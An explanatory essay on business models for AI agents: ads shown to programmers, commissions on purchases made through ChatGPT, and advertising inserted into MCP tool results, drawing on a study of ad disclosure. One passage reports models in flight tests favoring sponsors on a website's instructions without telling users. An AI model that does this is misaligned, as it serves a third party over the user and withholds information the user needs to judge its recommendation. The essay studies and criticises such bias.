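Advertising also needs someone to look at the screen. Every search produces a page that a person reads, so a search engine's costs and its advertising space grow together. An agent's cost grows with the number of steps it takes, but people have less need to watch those steps as agents improve. Amp never offered free credits for runs started by other software, because those runs gave it nowhere to show an ad. By July 2026, when it published *Subscriptions, At Last*, Amp was promoting agents that work in parallel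 on remote machines without supervision. A programmer who runs five of these agents instead of one uses five times as much computing but can't look at that many more ads.

By Amp's account, ads covered Amp Free's costs in October 2025, when free users got discounted models. Ads no longer covered the costs once Amp offered the best models and people used them for longer tasks. If good models become cheap enough, ads could again pay for a free agent, though probably a weaker one than subscribers get.

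Ad-funded agents also had to compete with steeply discounted subscriptions. Amp observed that $20 a month seemed to buy more than $1,000 of computing from OpenAI, over three times what Amp gave away. In *Joy & Curiosity #69*, Ball, a member of the Amp team, described the $200 subscriptions that programmers were using as heavily subsidized. These comparisons use the prices outside developers pay, which are probably higher than a company's cost of running its own models, so the real subsidy is smaller than it looks. Still, an ad-funded agent would look more attractive if such discounts ended.

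Amp reduced the free allowance again in May 2026 and introduced subscriptions in July. Its free tier now includes the software but no computing. Users link an existing subscription, such as ChatGPT's, or pay for what the agent uses. A provider that charges by use and adds a markup also has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when its agent does unnecessary work. Amp says it adds no markup for individuals.

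### A share of each sale

A commission doesn't depend on anyone watching the screen, so it suits an agent that works alone. OpenAI tried commissions with Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) described it at its launch in September 2025 as a way to earn money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing.

Merchants who used the sales platform Shopify paid a fee of 4% on each purchase completed in ChatGPT, which OpenAI confirmed in Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. In ChannelX (2026), Max Sinclair of Azoma.ai called this a bargain compared with Amazon's 8–15%. But merchants paid it on top of Shopify's own fees, and The Keyword noted that Google charged nothing extra for sales through its AI Mode and Gemini. Because of the fee, few merchants adopted Instant Checkout, Fortune (2026) reported, and the service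 was prone to errors. OpenAI retired it in March 2026.

A fee like this rewards the provider when its agent closes a sale quickly. Suppose a shopping task costs the provider 50 cents in computing. At a 4% fee, a purchase of $12.50 covers it. If only one task in five ends in a purchase, that purchase has to be $62.50 to cover all five. The provider can increase its profit by getting more users to buy or by doing less research for each of them.

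The fee can also affect which shop people buy from. Fortune reported that ChatGPT's ranking of merchants took into account whether they offered Instant Checkout. This may have helped users, since buying within the chat was convenient. But if one shop sold a lamp for $100 through Instant Checkout and another sold the same lamp for $97 without it, OpenAI would earn its $4 fee only on the first sale.

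On November 13, OpenAI announced a payment service that lets agents pay with a user's card without seeing its number (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The service has started with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, so it doesn't yet fund free users.

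Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This should stop most purchases the user didn't want. It offers less protection against a biased choice, because the user doesn't see which options the agent rejected. OpenAI expects people eventually to set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the purchases entirely to the agent, so many users would no longer look at individual items before paying.

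Merchants can also distort an agent's choices. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Even an agent that earns no commission may recommend a more expensive seller if it can't buy from the cheapest one.

### Ads in the tools that agents use

The company that runs an agent can earn commissions from it, and so can the outside providers of the tools it relies on, such as product searches and hotel listings. These providers can add ads to what their tools return. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software.

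Suppose a user connects an agent to a shopping server, a program that offers tools through MCP, and asks the agent to find a tent. Using the server's descriptions of its tools and their inputs, the model chooses the product search and enters "two-person tent". The server returns a list, which is added to the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. If the server's operator has added a paid tent to the list, the model reads the ad, along with its label if there is one. The user normally sees only what the model writes. If the user or the agent opens the tent's link, it may redirect through several other addresses before reaching the shop.

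Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for such ads in November 2026. They found 101,363 open endpoints (addresses where anyone can connect to an MCP server without a password) and sent test queries to tools that only look things up. They found evidence of ads on 579 endpoints (0.57%). Some of these only mentioned ads in their descriptions, while 226 returned ads. Of 122,656 software packages that people run on their own computers, 52 (0.04%) served ads.

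Ads in agent tools are therefore still rare, although these counts are a lower bound. Another 159,724 endpoints required credentials, and fewer than half of the tools the researchers considered safe to test returned a usable result. The number of servers also doesn't show how many people the ads reach, since one popular shopping server may handle more requests than thousands of abandoned ones. The researchers identified ads from labels and links and couldn't confirm that anyone had paid for them, so a few may not be ads.

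Operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers. They mostly used affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if someone buys. These can be fairly harmless, because an operator may just add its affiliate code to results the tool would have returned anyway, but an operator that relies on commissions has a reason to leave out shops that don't pay them. A paid listing is more likely to displace a better product, but the researchers traced them to operators on only nine servers, compared with 97 for affiliate links.

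Advertising companies are preparing for a larger market. Pouryousef and colleagues found 173 ad networks aimed at agents, though only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. Of these networks, 107 place ads only in chat apps and the programs people use to run agents. Names such as IdleDev and WaitLine suggest that some show ads to programmers while an agent works, much as Amp did.

The servers adapted their ads to what the user seemed to want. The researchers sent repeated queries to 171 tools and measured how much the ads overlapped, with 1 meaning identical ads. Repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose, usually by adding a wish to buy, lowered it by 0.40. The tools disclosed no more to people who seemed ready to buy, although those people had the most to lose from a biased recommendation.

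### What the agent learns about an ad

To measure disclosure, the researchers took five elements from US and EU guidance on advertising and checked whether each of 6,499 ads contained them.

| What the tool disclosed to the agent | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Who the advertiser is | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship behind the ad | 28.7% |
| An explicit label such as "Sponsored" | 9.3% |
| A separation between the ad and unpaid results | 6.5% |
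| Why the tool selected this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

The links weren't much more informative, since 64.9% hid their destination. Most of these led first to an address on the operator's own site, so an agent would have to open the link to learn which shop it was recommending. Ordinary ad blockers offer little help, because EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the links.

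Disclosure rules are written for a person who sees an ad next to its label. With MCP, the label goes to the model as text, which the model can repeat, reword or leave out. In the flight tests, models often didn't mention the sponsorship, although those models had instructions from the website to favor sponsors. Nobody has measured how often labels from real MCP tools reach the user. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest measuring this by feeding the responses they collected to working agents.

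An ad label can protect users who never hear about it. In experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues review, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", though this effect was weaker when the agent was told it was working for a booking platform. The effect also gives operators a reason not to label their ads, because they would lose sales to competitors that left theirs unlabeled.

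How well a user can scrutinize a recommendation therefore depends on how carefully the model checks the results. Someone reading a page of search results can skip the ads, but someone who receives a single recommendation may not know that it came from a list with paid entries. Consent is also weak, because the agent may send the server the user's location or preferences to fill in a search, and the user may never have read that server's terms.

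### A label the model can't remove

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard note to each paid item that an MCP tool returns. The note would mark the item as sponsored, name the advertiser, explain why the tool selected the ad, describe the commercial relationship and give the link's real destination. The user's agent app could then display the note beside the item, whatever the model wrote.

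MCP is a sensible place for this note because many operators insert their own ads, and a standard that only ad networks adopted would miss them. Software could also read the note easily, so a user could tell their agent to ignore paid items, and a directory of MCP servers could compare an operator's notes with its links.

Getting operators to fill in the note would be harder. Those who leave their ads unlabeled today would probably lose commissions by labeling them, and an audit can't easily check a link that hides its destination. Directories and the companies that make agents could require the note as a condition of access, but a company that earns commissions itself might not want to draw attention to them.

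An app also needs an item to display the note beside. If an agent reads 40 results, six of them paid, and writes one paragraph of advice, the app has to work out which of the six influenced the advice. For purchases, the best place for the note might be an approval screen like ChatGPT Wallet's, because the user is already checking what they are about to buy. But the note might change few decisions even there, since labels and a warning removed little of the assistant's influence in the bookshop experiment. It might help more if the agent used it earlier, to give paid items less weight before making a recommendation.
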